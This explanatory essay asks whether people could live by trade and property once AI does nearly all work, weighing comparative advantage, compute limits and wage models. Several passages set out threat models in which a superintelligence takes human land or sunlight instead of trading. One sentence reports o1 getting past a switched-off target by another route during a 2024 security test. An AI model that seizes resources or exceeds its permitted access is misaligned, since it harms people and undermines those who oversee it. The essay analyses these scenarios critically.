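# Could humans live by trade and property in an economy dominated by AI?

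## What would it mean for people to live by trade in an economy run by AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day do nearly all paid work, from farming and nursing to the research that leads to better AI. People would still need food, housing and medicine from an economy that no longer needed their labour. Economists, philosophers and writers on AI risk disagree about whether people could meet these needs through ordinary trade and property law. On the hopeful view, people need something to sell or rent out and a legal order in which buyers pay, but they need not govern the economy or share the values of the machines in it. On the gloomy view, that legal order would break down.

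### Three sources of income

Someone who cannot produce everything they need to live needs an income, which can come from wages, property or transfers. Transfers are payments, such as pensions and benefits, that a state, charity or relative makes without asking for work in return. Suppose a person needs $30,000 a year. They could get it by working 2,000 hours at $15 an hour, by owning $750,000 of property that yields 4% a year, or by receiving transfers of $2,500 a month.

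Most people of working age depend on wages, and firms report hardly any effect of AI on employment so far, which is very far from an economy without human work. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports Census Bureau data from the winter of 2025–26, when 95.7% of the American firms surveyed said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. The rest split about evenly between more staff and fewer. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and on average the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three.

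In such an economy, people with property would become rentiers, living on income from what they own rather than from work. Rentiers include people of modest means, such as a retired teacher who lives on the rent from a flat and the dividends from a few shares.

A person can live on income from any source only if three conditions hold. The person must have something to sell, own property, or be entitled to transfer payments. The income must cover the cost of living. And someone must enforce the person's claim to it when others don't want to honour it.

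Any of these can fail while the others hold. A man may find work every day but earn too little to eat. A woman may own a flat whose rent would keep her in comfort, but have a tenant who has stopped paying and a court that will not hear her case. Even in a rich and lawful economy, a person who owns nothing and whose work nobody wants has no claim for the courts to uphold. Economists who argue that AIs would have reason to trade with people usually rely on comparative advantage, the idea that even a party worse at everything has something worth selling. Such an argument therefore leaves open how much the trade would pay and whether the AIs would keep to its terms.

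### Property, enforcement and expropriation

A property right is a claim to use a thing, keep what it earns and exclude others from it. It works because other people go along with it, and it doesn't need a statute behind it. A post on the economics site Econlib (2006) gives the example of a student in a crowded cafeteria who puts a book bag on a seat, goes to get food, and expects to find both the bag and the seat on coming back. The post also describes the opposite case, a speed limit that nobody obeys. A driver going five miles an hour over the limit would be shocked to get a ticket on a road where everyone else is going fifteen over.

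Enforcement is the power and willingness of a group or institution to make others honour a claim. In the cafeteria, the other diners' disapproval is usually enough. A claim to a house needs a land registry, a court, and police who will act on the court's order. The owner needs both power and willingness, because a sympathetic judge can't remove squatters without bailiffs, and a strong police force is no help if it sides with the squatters.

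People put up with this system because it is useful to them. Guive Assadi, a blogger who works at a company that sells AI training environments, describes two benefits of property in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*). It saves people a lot of trouble, because a homeowner does not have to look for an empty house each evening. It also rewards effort, because someone who keeps a restaurant's profits has a reason to clean its floors.

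Expropriation is taking property without the owner's consent and without full payment. For example, a city expropriates a homeowner if it takes their house for a new road and pays a tenth of its price. Expropriation can be done by law as well as by force. A parliament could vote that only people who work may hold land, and everyone who lives on rent from land instead of working would lose that income. People who live on state transfers are even more exposed, because the state both owes them the money and would have to enforce the debt.

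### Who owns the AIs

What "trade with AIs" means depends on who, if anyone, owns the AIs.

Companies own AI systems at present. If that continued, an AI would be equipment, like a lorry or a loom, and people would trade with the company that runs it. When a customer pays for legal advice from an AI model, for example, the profit goes to the company's shareholders. People can own the AIs that do the work under this arrangement, but that doesn't help those who hold no shares. The risk of being cheated or robbed would come from other people and the states they run.

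AIs might instead own themselves, which would let them refuse a job, keep their wages, sign contracts and buy land. Filan describes such a world around 2100, in which AIs do basically all the work, people live off the land and companies they own, and the AIs are willing to sell to them. Assadi accepts this description. When Filan asks what would be left for people to own, Assadi lists land, ordinary companies, the firms that supply data and computing power, and the firms that build AIs. He compares the change to the end of slavery, after which former slaveholders kept their other property.

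The trouble with that comparison is size. If AIs do all the work, then the AIs themselves are a large part of what is worth owning, and a firm that builds them gets its money back only if the AIs choose to repay it. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, sees this as an advantage, because firms would have a commercial reason to build AIs that want to repay their makers. He would extend the rights only to AIs whose aims stay fairly consistent across situations, which excludes current models.

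The remaining possibility is an AI that no owner can switch off and no court can reach. It might still buy things, such as electricity, chips or a favour. But from the start, the seller would have no way to enforce the deal, and would have to take payment in advance or trust the AI to keep its word in order to trade again. Such exchange could continue, and might even pay well for a while.

### Hanson's argument and the reply to it

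The proposal that people could retire into an economy of machines goes back to *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had asked his students what sort of robots they would want in the future, and most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and low in status. Experts at a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, were willing to accept powerful robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought that law mattered most and that both groups had missed this.

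If you had to leave your country and choose another, he wrote, you would want one where your skills were valued, good things were cheap, and theft and violence were kept in check. You would hardly choose it because its people were sickly and dim, or because of how they answered a survey of values. If you were retiring there, demand for your skills would matter less, but prices and safety would matter just as much.

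Hanson applied this to two periods. Until robots are vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, because such robots make good partners. After that, people will have few skills to offer and, like the retiree, will mostly need the locals to respect property. He expected that in an immensely rich economy, human "retirement income" would buy a comfortable, if not central, place.

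In this picture, people no longer earn wages in the later period, so they depend entirely on property and law. Hanson's legal condition is that robots should keep the peace with people by the same law they use among themselves. Breaking that law would disrupt the robots' own dealings, whereas a separate law to protect people could lapse without any robot noticing.

The analogy is weaker on the other two conditions. Someone who moves abroad to retire has savings, and Hanson does not discuss people who would reach the age of robots without any. He later conceded part of the point about prices in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a restatement of the argument. He grants that even where peace holds, people may reasonably fear that richer parties will outbid them. His example is people a century ago who foresaw cars replacing horses. Someone who lives on income from property and is outbid in this way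 keeps every legal right but can afford less and less of what the rich also want, especially land.

Readers of the original post also objected. One asked why engineers shouldn't give robots other good values too, if they can build them to value obedience to law. Another agreed that a shared law was the right aim, but thought it would hold only if many AIs competed, and would fail under a single centre of power.

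That second objection is close to the best-known reply to Hanson, which is that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) has no need to trade. Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, places the 2009 post in Hanson's long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Assadi, who sides with property, says the classical writers on AI risk thought that one AI might rapidly surpass all of human civilisation. They reasoned that such an AI would have no practical reason to buy what it could take, because it would not need the existing economy and no other agents would be left to draw a lesson from the theft.

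Hanson and his critics are largely talking about different worlds. His condition, that robots use the same law among themselves as with people, assumes that there are several robots with disputes to settle. If a single AI or one tightly united group holds decisive power, there are no such disputes, and so no law among robots for people to share. This is true even if the dominant AI or group treats people well.

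Which world comes about depends a good deal on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes decades, many firms and countries will have strong AIs at each stage, and courts and contracts can adapt to them as they arrive. If it takes weeks, the first system to far exceed human ability may have no rivals. Assadi discusses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. Doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5. When AIs do the research, better software means more research effort, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

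Assadi calls the available estimates of *r* extremely noisy and thinks there is about an even chance that the recent figure for AI is above 1. Yet he gives such a runaway process only a 5–10% chance, because past progress also depended on ever more chips and data, and neither could grow quickly enough to keep up. Much of his confidence in property depends on that judgement, so a reader who puts the chance at 50% should be much less confident in property.

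The argument revived between 2024 and 2026. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed keeping the peace by giving AIs legal rights, assuming that AIs would want to hire people. Assadi dropped that assumption and argued that AIs would spare even owners who do no work, because the AIs would fear being the next target.

There are now five main camps. Hanson and those who agree with him trust in laws shared by people and machines. Salib, Goldstein and Assadi think such laws will last only if they also give AIs rights. Those who follow the classical argument say no law can bind a system able to overpower everyone, so its values have to be right from the beginning. Writers on gradual disempowerment fear that governments and companies will stop heeding people once they no longer need them, and don't expect any seizure of power. Others want AIs designed to refuse illegal orders, even from their owners.

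### AI in the economy in late 2026

By late 2026 AI was a common tool in business but was far from running it. In the Census Bureau's survey for October 19 to November 1, 24.2% of American employers reported using AI and 13.9% did not know whether they did, after the survey's wording changed from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that the average over six surveys was 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees. Use can be very light. In the October spending data of Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), the median firm paid $16.32 per employee a month for AI. AI's abilities have grown faster than its use. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant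 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do less well at work that calls for judgement. METR's staff found that none of the tests AI models designed for them were useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI can manage in real work are far shorter than METR's chart implies. An AI also still cannot legally own anything. It may place orders and move money, but the account belongs to a person or a company.

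## Does comparative advantage mean AIs would trade with people?

In the early nineteenth century, the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them needs less labour to make every good. By the same reasoning, an AI that does everything better than people could still have reason to buy from them. Critics of this argument from comparative advantage mostly accept Ricardo's arithmetic but dispute his assumptions.

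### Ricardo's result in numbers

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make either 100 units of software or 10 meals, and a person can make either one unit of software or one meal. The AI has the absolute advantage in both goods because it makes more of each per hour. But whether both sides can gain from trade depends on opportunity cost, which here is the software each gives up to make a meal. The AI gives up 10 units per meal and the person gives up one, so the person has the comparative advantage in cooking, despite being ten times slower at it.

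Both sides gain at any price between 1 and 10 units of software per meal. At a price of 5, the person cooks for an hour, sells the meal and gets 5 units of software instead of the 1 they could have written in that time. The AI pays 5 units for the meal and saves the six minutes it would have spent cooking, in which it can write 10 units, so it gains 5. Together they gain 9 units, and the price determines how they split them.

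| Price of a meal (units of software) | Person's gain | AI's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 |

If a company owns the AI, the company collects the AI's gain and the sums stay the same. An AI doesn't eat, so "meals" must stand for something it can use or resell.

Ricardo's reasoning does not determine where the price falls within this range. A single dominant AI buying from millions of people could offer barely more than 1. If many AIs competed for cooks and were still short of meals, they would bid the price up to nearly 10. Even then, an hour of the person's work would buy only what the AI can make in six minutes. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues more generally that some human work can stay valuable while wages collapse.

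The gains from trade arise because the AI is better than the person by a larger factor at one task than at the other. If it could cook 100 meals an hour, it would give up 1 unit of software for each meal, the same as the person does, and no exchange of meals for software would leave both better off. If it could cook 80 meals an hour, it would give up 1.25 units for each meal, and the two could share a gain of a quarter of a unit on each meal the person cooked for it.

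*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* restates Ricardo's example, in which England without trade needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. The two countries can produce more in total if each specialises. The example assumes that either country may refuse to trade, that neither can replace the other's workers with more of its own, that dealing with foreigners costs little, and that neither will seize what the other has. These assumptions are less safe for people and AIs.

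### The freedom to refuse

When economists say that both sides gain from trade, they mean compared with not trading. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this comparison only makes sense if each side owns itself and so can choose to be left alone. In Ricardo's example, a country that doesn't trade can still support itself. The essay contrasts this with a world in which a dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine or cloth. The dictator would still assign the work by comparative advantage, since that gets the most out of both countries. But the alternative for the Portuguese is now death, and how well they live depends on what the dictator wants.

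People who doubt that comparative advantage will protect human workers often point to horses, which lost their work to motor vehicles and were slaughtered. The essay argues that Ricardo's result never applied to horses because they didn't own themselves. No horse agreed to pull a cart in return for hay, and none could refuse and live on its own pasture. This answers the objection to the theory but offers people little reassurance, since the essay concludes that the conditions for mutual gain would probably not hold with a superintelligence.

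Self-ownership may also not be enough. The person in the example can turn down any price below 1 because they can make a meal in an hour on their own, but this requires a kitchen, ingredients and somewhere to put them. Someone with none of these would go hungry if they refused, so they might accept half a unit.

### More AIs in place of people

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's arithmetic and gives his own example, in which trade cuts the stronger country's labour from 26 hours to 25 and the weaker country's from 50 to 45, for the same consumption. He objects that the calculation assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. England could not turn Portuguese vineyards into more English workers, but the owner of an AI can turn land and electricity into more AI.

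Suppose the person works eight hours a day and cooks eight meals, which are worth at most 80 units of software to the AI. Suppose also that the energy and land that support the person for a day could instead run a second copy of the AI for an hour, and that the copy would write 100 units in that hour. Anyone who wants the most software would then pay more for those resources than the person can earn with them. The person still has a comparative advantage in cooking, but richer buyers outbid them for the land and energy they live on. Hanson conceded that it was reasonable to fear this outcome.

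### The cost of dealing, and the case of the ants

A common objection to the idea of trade with AIs is that people don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that ants could in fact do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, or carrying glue into cracks.

Ants would also be cheap to hire. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. She estimates that a colony strips about 70 grams of meat a day from a carcass, more than the weight of the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. People in the United States charge around $35 an hour for light cleaning.

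In Grace's view, what prevents this trade is the lack of a common language. Nobody can explain a job to an ant or offer it a wage, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AIs and people can talk to each other, so they wouldn't face this obstacle.

Her reply removes one reason to expect no trade, but she concedes that another may appear. Ants can do things that people cannot, whereas AIs may in time do everything that people can. She still expects even an unskilled creature to be worth something, because it can move out of the way, and "go over there and we won't kill you" would already be a useful message to an ant. This bargain is very different from Ricardo's, because the ants, like the conquered Portuguese, would die without a deal, and they would gain only survival from it.

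Talking is also only part of the work of dealing with someone. At a price of 5, the AI in the example gains 5 units of software per meal, which it could write in three minutes. If it spends longer than that finding a cook, explaining the order and checking the food, it would do better to cook the meal itself. Even at the lowest price, trading saves it less than five and a half minutes per meal. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, the blogger Steve Newman expects that an AI could often finish a job faster than a customer could explain it to a person.

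Newman also objects that most work uses up materials or puts something valuable at risk, and that a worse worker wastes or damages more. Suppose the ingredients for a meal are worth 20 units of software and the person spoils one set in three. Each good meal then wastes half a set, or 10 units, which is more than the 9 units the two sides would together gain from the trade. One of Newman's readers replied that human work would still sell because it would be much cheaper, with the AIs all busy developing fusion power and curing disease. Low pay makes up for slow work, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the spoiled ingredients. The objection is strongest for surgery or driving, where a mistake can kill someone, and weak for work that uses little besides time.

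### Taking, and the $77 of sunlight

At a price of 5, the AI gains 40 units of software a day from the person's eight meals. It might instead be able to seize the person's land and get 60 units a day from it. The AI would still prefer trade if theft led to losses of more than 20 units a day from fighting, punishment or lost business with others who no longer trusted it. Ricardo's model doesn't specify how large those losses would be.

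Yudkowsky makes the same point about European settlers in America, whose gains from trading with the people there might have been smaller than the value of the land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds the correction that Ricardo's model does imply Europe could have grown richer by peaceful trade, but doesn't imply that trade is more profitable than conquest. A conqueror may also take both the land and the labour.

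Yudkowsky's best-known argument on this subject is that superintelligences would not leave Earth its sunlight just because they could easily spare it. He is responding to some enthusiasts for fast AI progress, who hold that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines superintelligences that build a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a gap for it would reduce the energy they collect by that share. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77.18, and Arnault will not send a stranger that amount just because he would hardly miss it.

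People might try to buy the sunlight instead, but they could do so only if what they made with it were worth more to the superintelligences than what the superintelligences could make with it themselves. Comparative advantage gives no reason to expect that, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd. He compares buying the sunlight to getting $77 out of Arnault for an Oreo cookie. Even if Arnault values a cookie at more than $77, he won't pay that much if he can get one for less elsewhere.

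Near the end, he says he is refuting the claim that superintelligences would spare us because the solar system is large, even if they cared nothing for us. The argument works against that claim, because a mind with no interest in our survival has no reason to give up even the small amount of resources needed to spare us.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that a superintelligence would care nothing for people, which he argues elsewhere. He agrees that if one did care a little, keeping people alive would take little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone, and that is a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. His argument also assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the light it can get. For this he cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model found its target switched off by mistake and got in another way. The test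 is good evidence of persistence at a set task, but much weaker evidence of how much sunlight a later system would want.

The comparison with Arnault also assumes that the superintelligences already own the sunlight, as Arnault owns the $77 he is asked to give away. He could no doubt outspend most people in a fight, but he doesn't take $77 from their wallets because the law and other people would make him regret it. So the $77 argument has force only where no one can make a superintelligence regret taking the light.

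### Scarce computing power

The best case for continued trade addresses the problem of AIs multiplying. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. He argues that AI runs on computing power, or compute, while human brains and muscles don't. Compute is limited at any moment, however fast the supply grows, so using it for one job means not using it for another.

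In his example, a fixed amount of compute produces $1,000 of value if an AI uses it to see a patient for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The same compute produces $2,000 if the AI does electrical engineering instead. Suppose the doctor's next-best job would produce $50. The total is then $2,200 if the AI does engineering and the doctor sees the patient, but only $1,050 if the AI sees the patient and the doctor takes the other job. So the patient sees the human doctor, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the clinic. Econlib also bases its case for human work on the idea that people are short of time while AI is short of compute.

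Readers told Smith that he didn't understand how cheap compute would become. He answered that cheaper AI makes society richer, that richer people want more from AI, and that the value of its best uses therefore keeps rising. This is only partly convincing. The opportunity cost of using an AI depends on the best job that still lacks compute, and once AIs have done the $2,000 engineering, the next job may be worth less. If it is worth less than $850 in the example, the total is higher with the AI in the clinic and the doctor in her $50 job. She would still have a comparative advantage in something, but her work would be worth a quarter of what it was in the clinic.

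Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which compute keeps expanding. In the model, wages settle at the opportunity cost of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. People may keep some work, but only work that isn't essential for growth.

The limit on compute also has to come from something that constrains only AI. Smith acknowledges that energy doesn't meet this condition, because people need it too, and the owners of AI might bid its price so high that others couldn't afford food. Agribusiness already takes most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short. Smith hopes that something other than energy limits the supply of chips, and points to Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

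Newman's *Conversation with Noah Smith* reproduces the emails in which the two debated this question in March 2024. Newman asked why someone who cared only about wealth wouldn't put everything into more chip factories. A farm robot could instead clear land for a factory, he argued, and the electricity that lights people's homes could power its construction. He said each new factory would be more expensive under Rock's Law, but the world would keep building them. Smith replied that the outcome depended on technology, and that a cap on the energy used by data centres would be enough to protect human jobs.

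Smith and Newman ended up agreeing on most points. Work for people would be plentiful if nature or law limited the amount of AI, though Newman doubted that nature would. Without a limit, governments could share out wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources and paying everyone from the proceeds. With neither a limit nor redistribution, a large part of the population could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced the full range of human skills.

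When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not guaranteed. He now presents the essay as a case for laws to keep data centres from using too much energy and land. That makes it a weaker argument against worry than its title implies. Newman had already noticed that Smith moves, in the original, from economics to the expectation that governments won't let people starve.

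Seb Krier of Google DeepMind has built an interactive tool that illustrates the case for human work. It divides tasks between people and AIs to get the most output, and it assigns some to people even if the AIs are far better at everything. The tool does not show what anyone would earn, and Krier has acknowledged that people would need other arrangements to flourish.

If the amount of AI is fixed, a superintelligence does better to pay people for crafts than to make them itself, because every hour it spends on crafts is an hour lost to research. One critic called it absurd for people to do arts and crafts while a superintelligence does research at ten thousand times their level, and said that AI would get more for its money by doing everything itself. The critic may well be right if the AI can instead spend those wages on running more copies of itself.

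*If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* describes a later model that also lets users set their own assumptions. In one scenario, where compute is not the limiting factor, employment in 2030 is 28% below the baseline, though wages for more skilled work have risen. By 2040 people can't compete for simple tasks at all. These figures follow from the chosen settings, so they illustrate how much depends on the supply of compute but are not forecasts.

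### AIs that buy only from themselves

Two recent papers consider what happens to people's money if an AI doesn't want what people sell.

*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading game with two people, an AI and a single unit of money. Whoever receives the money can spend it next.

| Who holds the money | Value of buying from the AI | Value of buying from a person |
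|---|---|---|
| First person | 100 | 5 |
| Second person | 80 | 100 |
| AI | 1,000 (doing the work itself) | 30 |

The AI always does best by paying itself, so money that reaches it never comes back to people. If the first person buys from the AI, they get 100 once and nothing afterward. If they buy from the second person, they get only 5, but the second person spends the money with them in the next round, so they can spend it again in the round after that.

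Which is better depends on patience, which economists measure with a discount factor, γ, the value today of one unit of benefit in the next round. Buying from the other person brings 5 every second round, worth 5/(1 − γ²) in total, which is more than 100 only if γ is above about 0.975. At 0.99 the total is about 251, and the first person should avoid the AI. At 0.95 it is about 51, and they should take the 100 and go broke. The second person always does better buying from the first, because even one such purchase is worth more to them than buying from the AI. So if the first person is patient enough, the two people trade with each other for ever and neither buys from the AI. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

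Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach a more general result. They give each party a fixed rule for dividing its spending and compare the long-run benefits. Suppose Ann gets a benefit of *a* from each dollar she spends on her own production and *b* from each dollar she spends with Bob. If Bob spends all his money with her and she spends none with him, she ends up holding all the money and gets *a* per dollar in every round. If she spends all of hers with him too, she holds half the money on average and gets *b*/2. So buying from Bob benefits her only if *b* is at least twice *a*. If Bob spends only half his money with her, *b* must be at least three times *a*. The same holds for Bob, so trade takes place only if each side at least doubles its benefit per dollar. Even then, not trading remains an equilibrium, since neither side gains by being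 the first to buy.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AIs and two people, where either AI gives any buyer more per dollar than either person does. In every equilibrium, the AIs and the people don't trade with each other.

This result differs from Ricardo's, in which the worse producer always finds a buyer, because prices work differently. In the meals example, the person sells to a far better cook by charging 5 units for something that would cost the AI 10. In both papers, a dollar buys a fixed benefit from each seller, so a worse seller cannot attract buyers by charging less. The total amount of money is also fixed. If people could cut their prices, an AI might find their work a bargain, and some of the money would return to people.

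The AI in the trading game also wants money for a peculiar reason, which is that a party without money can't do even its own work. Otherwise, an AI that only ever pays itself would seem to have no use for people's money and no reason to sell to them. People in the real world could go on cooking for each other, and could issue their own currency to do it. But they would still need land and energy, which the game leaves out and which the AIs might want to buy.

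The papers are more convincing about an AI that would not buy anything people make at any price, perhaps because dealing with people costs more than their work is worth. Accepting lower wages would not help, and people could pay for the AI's goods only with what they own. A family might sell a field to pay for a year of medical care from an AI. The next year it would need something else to sell, unless the AI had been willing to rent the field instead of buying it.

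## Would wages cover the cost of living?

Even if the courts worked, nobody stole, and AIs and their owners kept every promise, a person who owned nothing would still have to earn enough to live on. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee them any minimum level of pay. Their wage could be positive but too low to buy enough food, such as ten cents an hour.

### Staples, paperclips and horses

Suppose a person needs one unit of raw material a day to stay alive. In an hour, they can turn one unit into one paperclip or two staples. Anyone may build an AI with one unit and run it on one unit a day. In an hour, it turns one unit into three paperclips or three staples.

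To make one staple, the person gives up half a paperclip and the AI gives up a whole one, so the person has the comparative advantage in staples. But an AI that runs day and night makes 72 staples a day and uses 25 units, including its upkeep. Each staple therefore costs about 0.35 units, ignoring the small cost of building the AI, and competition pushes the price down to that level. The person's two staples sell for about 0.69 units, which is less than the material in them costs, so an employer would lose money even if the person worked for free.

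This person wastes material, so suppose they improve and get three staples from each unit, as the AI does. In an eight-hour day they make 24 staples, which sell for 8.33 units and contain 8 units of material. An employer can pay them at most a third of a unit a day, and they need a whole one. They now produce as much per hour as the AI but still can't feed themselves, because hiring them saves the employer only eight hours of the AI's upkeep. If the AI needed three units a day to run, their wage would be just enough to live on.

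Farm horses faced a similar problem when tractors replaced them. Southeast AgNet (2026), a farming news outlet, cites census figures showing that the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to about 4.1 million in 1954, while the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million. Horses could still pull a plough as well as before, but tractors made their work worth less, and a farmer keeps a working horse only while its work is worth more than its feed. The decline of farm horses is a reason to worry about wages, but it doesn't predict what would happen to people, who have rights that horses lacked.

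### Workers that can be copied

Economists usually assume that in a competitive market a worker earns their marginal product, the extra output that comes from adding one more worker. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay published by the research group Epoch AI, starts from a standard equation for output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *A* is the level of technology. The wage is *aA* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ. Because *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as labour becomes more plentiful. Barnett defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace people in every kind of work. Each new copy of an AGI adds to *L*.

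If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, wages fall by 60% when AGIs multiply the labour force by ten and capital stays the same. If capital also grows tenfold, wages don't fall. Barnett thinks capital could be scarce for a while, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. But AGIs could also help to build railways and improve technology, so he finds it plausible that wages would hold up or rise for many years.

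He is more pessimistic about the long run because nobody can make more land, and energy is also limited. With exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, wages halve if labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land. A worker on $60,000 a year would drop to $30,000, and to about $15,000 after a millionfold expansion. That is a slow decline, and doubling *A* would cancel the first halving. But this equation fixes land's share of income at a tenth. If machines couldn't easily make do with less land each, that share would rise and wages would fall faster.

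Barnett argues that better technology can't keep wages up for ever, because it can't keep improving. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, scarcity of land pushes wages down again, as it did before the Industrial Revolution. Hunger set a floor on wages then, because when they fell too low workers died and labour became scarce. If AGIs can do the same work, the floor is the cost of running them, which could be far below what a person needs to live.

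Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045 and a two in three chance by 2125. He didn't derive these odds from the equation. Physical limits may be thousands of years away, so the 2045 figure depends mostly on whether AGIs multiply faster than the tools and buildings they need.

### When wages rise

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that people with strong views on this question often overlook their own assumptions. The two that matter most are whether AI is a perfect substitute for people or only a close one, and what happens to output if the number of people and machines doubles while technology stays the same.

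| If people and machines double, output... | AI is a close substitute | AI is a perfect substitute |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | wages may rise or fall | wages fall |
| doubles | wages rise | wages may end higher or lower |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

In one of Trammell's examples, machines can produce everything by themselves, but people still add something to the machines' work. In its simplest form, output is (√*K* + √*L*)², where *K* is the number of machines and *L* is the number of workers. With one worker and one machine, output is 4 and the wage is 2. With one worker and 10,000 machines, output is 10,201 and the wage is 101. The worker's pay rises about fiftyfold, even though their share of output falls from half to about 1%.

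Trammell also disputes the common intuition that nobody will pay a decent wage for work a robot can do for the price of a kilowatt-hour. He argues that if a kilowatt-hour can do that much, its owner can charge a lot for it, and that wages fall across the whole economy only if something else, such as land, becomes scarce as robots multiply. He thinks this scarcity has little effect at present because natural resources account for a small share of total spending. Barnett replied that he and Trammell had set out almost the same conditions, and that he found those for wages below subsistence fairly plausible.

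Wages can also fall even when land is plentiful, if firms change what they buy. A delivery firm can spend money on vans for human drivers or on robots that deliver alone. If the robots improve much faster than the vans, the firm moves its money into robots, and the drivers produce less because they have less equipment. In Trammell's model of this, wages fall towards zero unless the technology that helps people work also improves.

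*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a survey of the research by Trammell and Korinek, concludes that wages could rise or fall even though labour's share of income would plummet. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) similarly finds that labour income can persist when almost all tasks are automated if people become productive enough at the few tasks left to them, or have enough capital to work with.

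### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change on the way to full automation. It divides work into small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. Production requires every task, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. A warehouse with a thousand robots and one task that only a person can do will therefore pay that person well.

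In one version of the model, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%. By then, so few tasks need a person that some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and they earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. That wage is the same as when machines can't do any tasks.

Trammell calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of this low level misguided, and says he confirmed with Korinek that their method had no particular justification. Even if robots could replace people, tools such as drills and lorries would still make people more productive. Korinek and Suh's model is therefore better evidence that wages could drop suddenly than of how low they would end up.

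If machines can never do some tasks, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative figures, wages grow fastest when machines take on 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and collapse in the long run if the rate is above 18%. A burst of automation may also cut wages until investment catches up, which happens around year nine in their simulation. If human work has a maximum complexity, machines can eventually do all of it, and wages collapse however much people save. Wages rise a little before collapsing if this takes 20 years, but collapse after about three years if it takes five.

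Wages can rise before they collapse, so current job figures are very weak evidence about full automation. Firms have reported only a tiny effect so far, as one would expect while people still do most tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, projects that in an extreme scenario, pay in cognitive jobs in 2030 would be 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs would grow faster than it otherwise would. People still have plenty of work in that scenario, so even if it came true, it would not settle what happens once machines can do everything.

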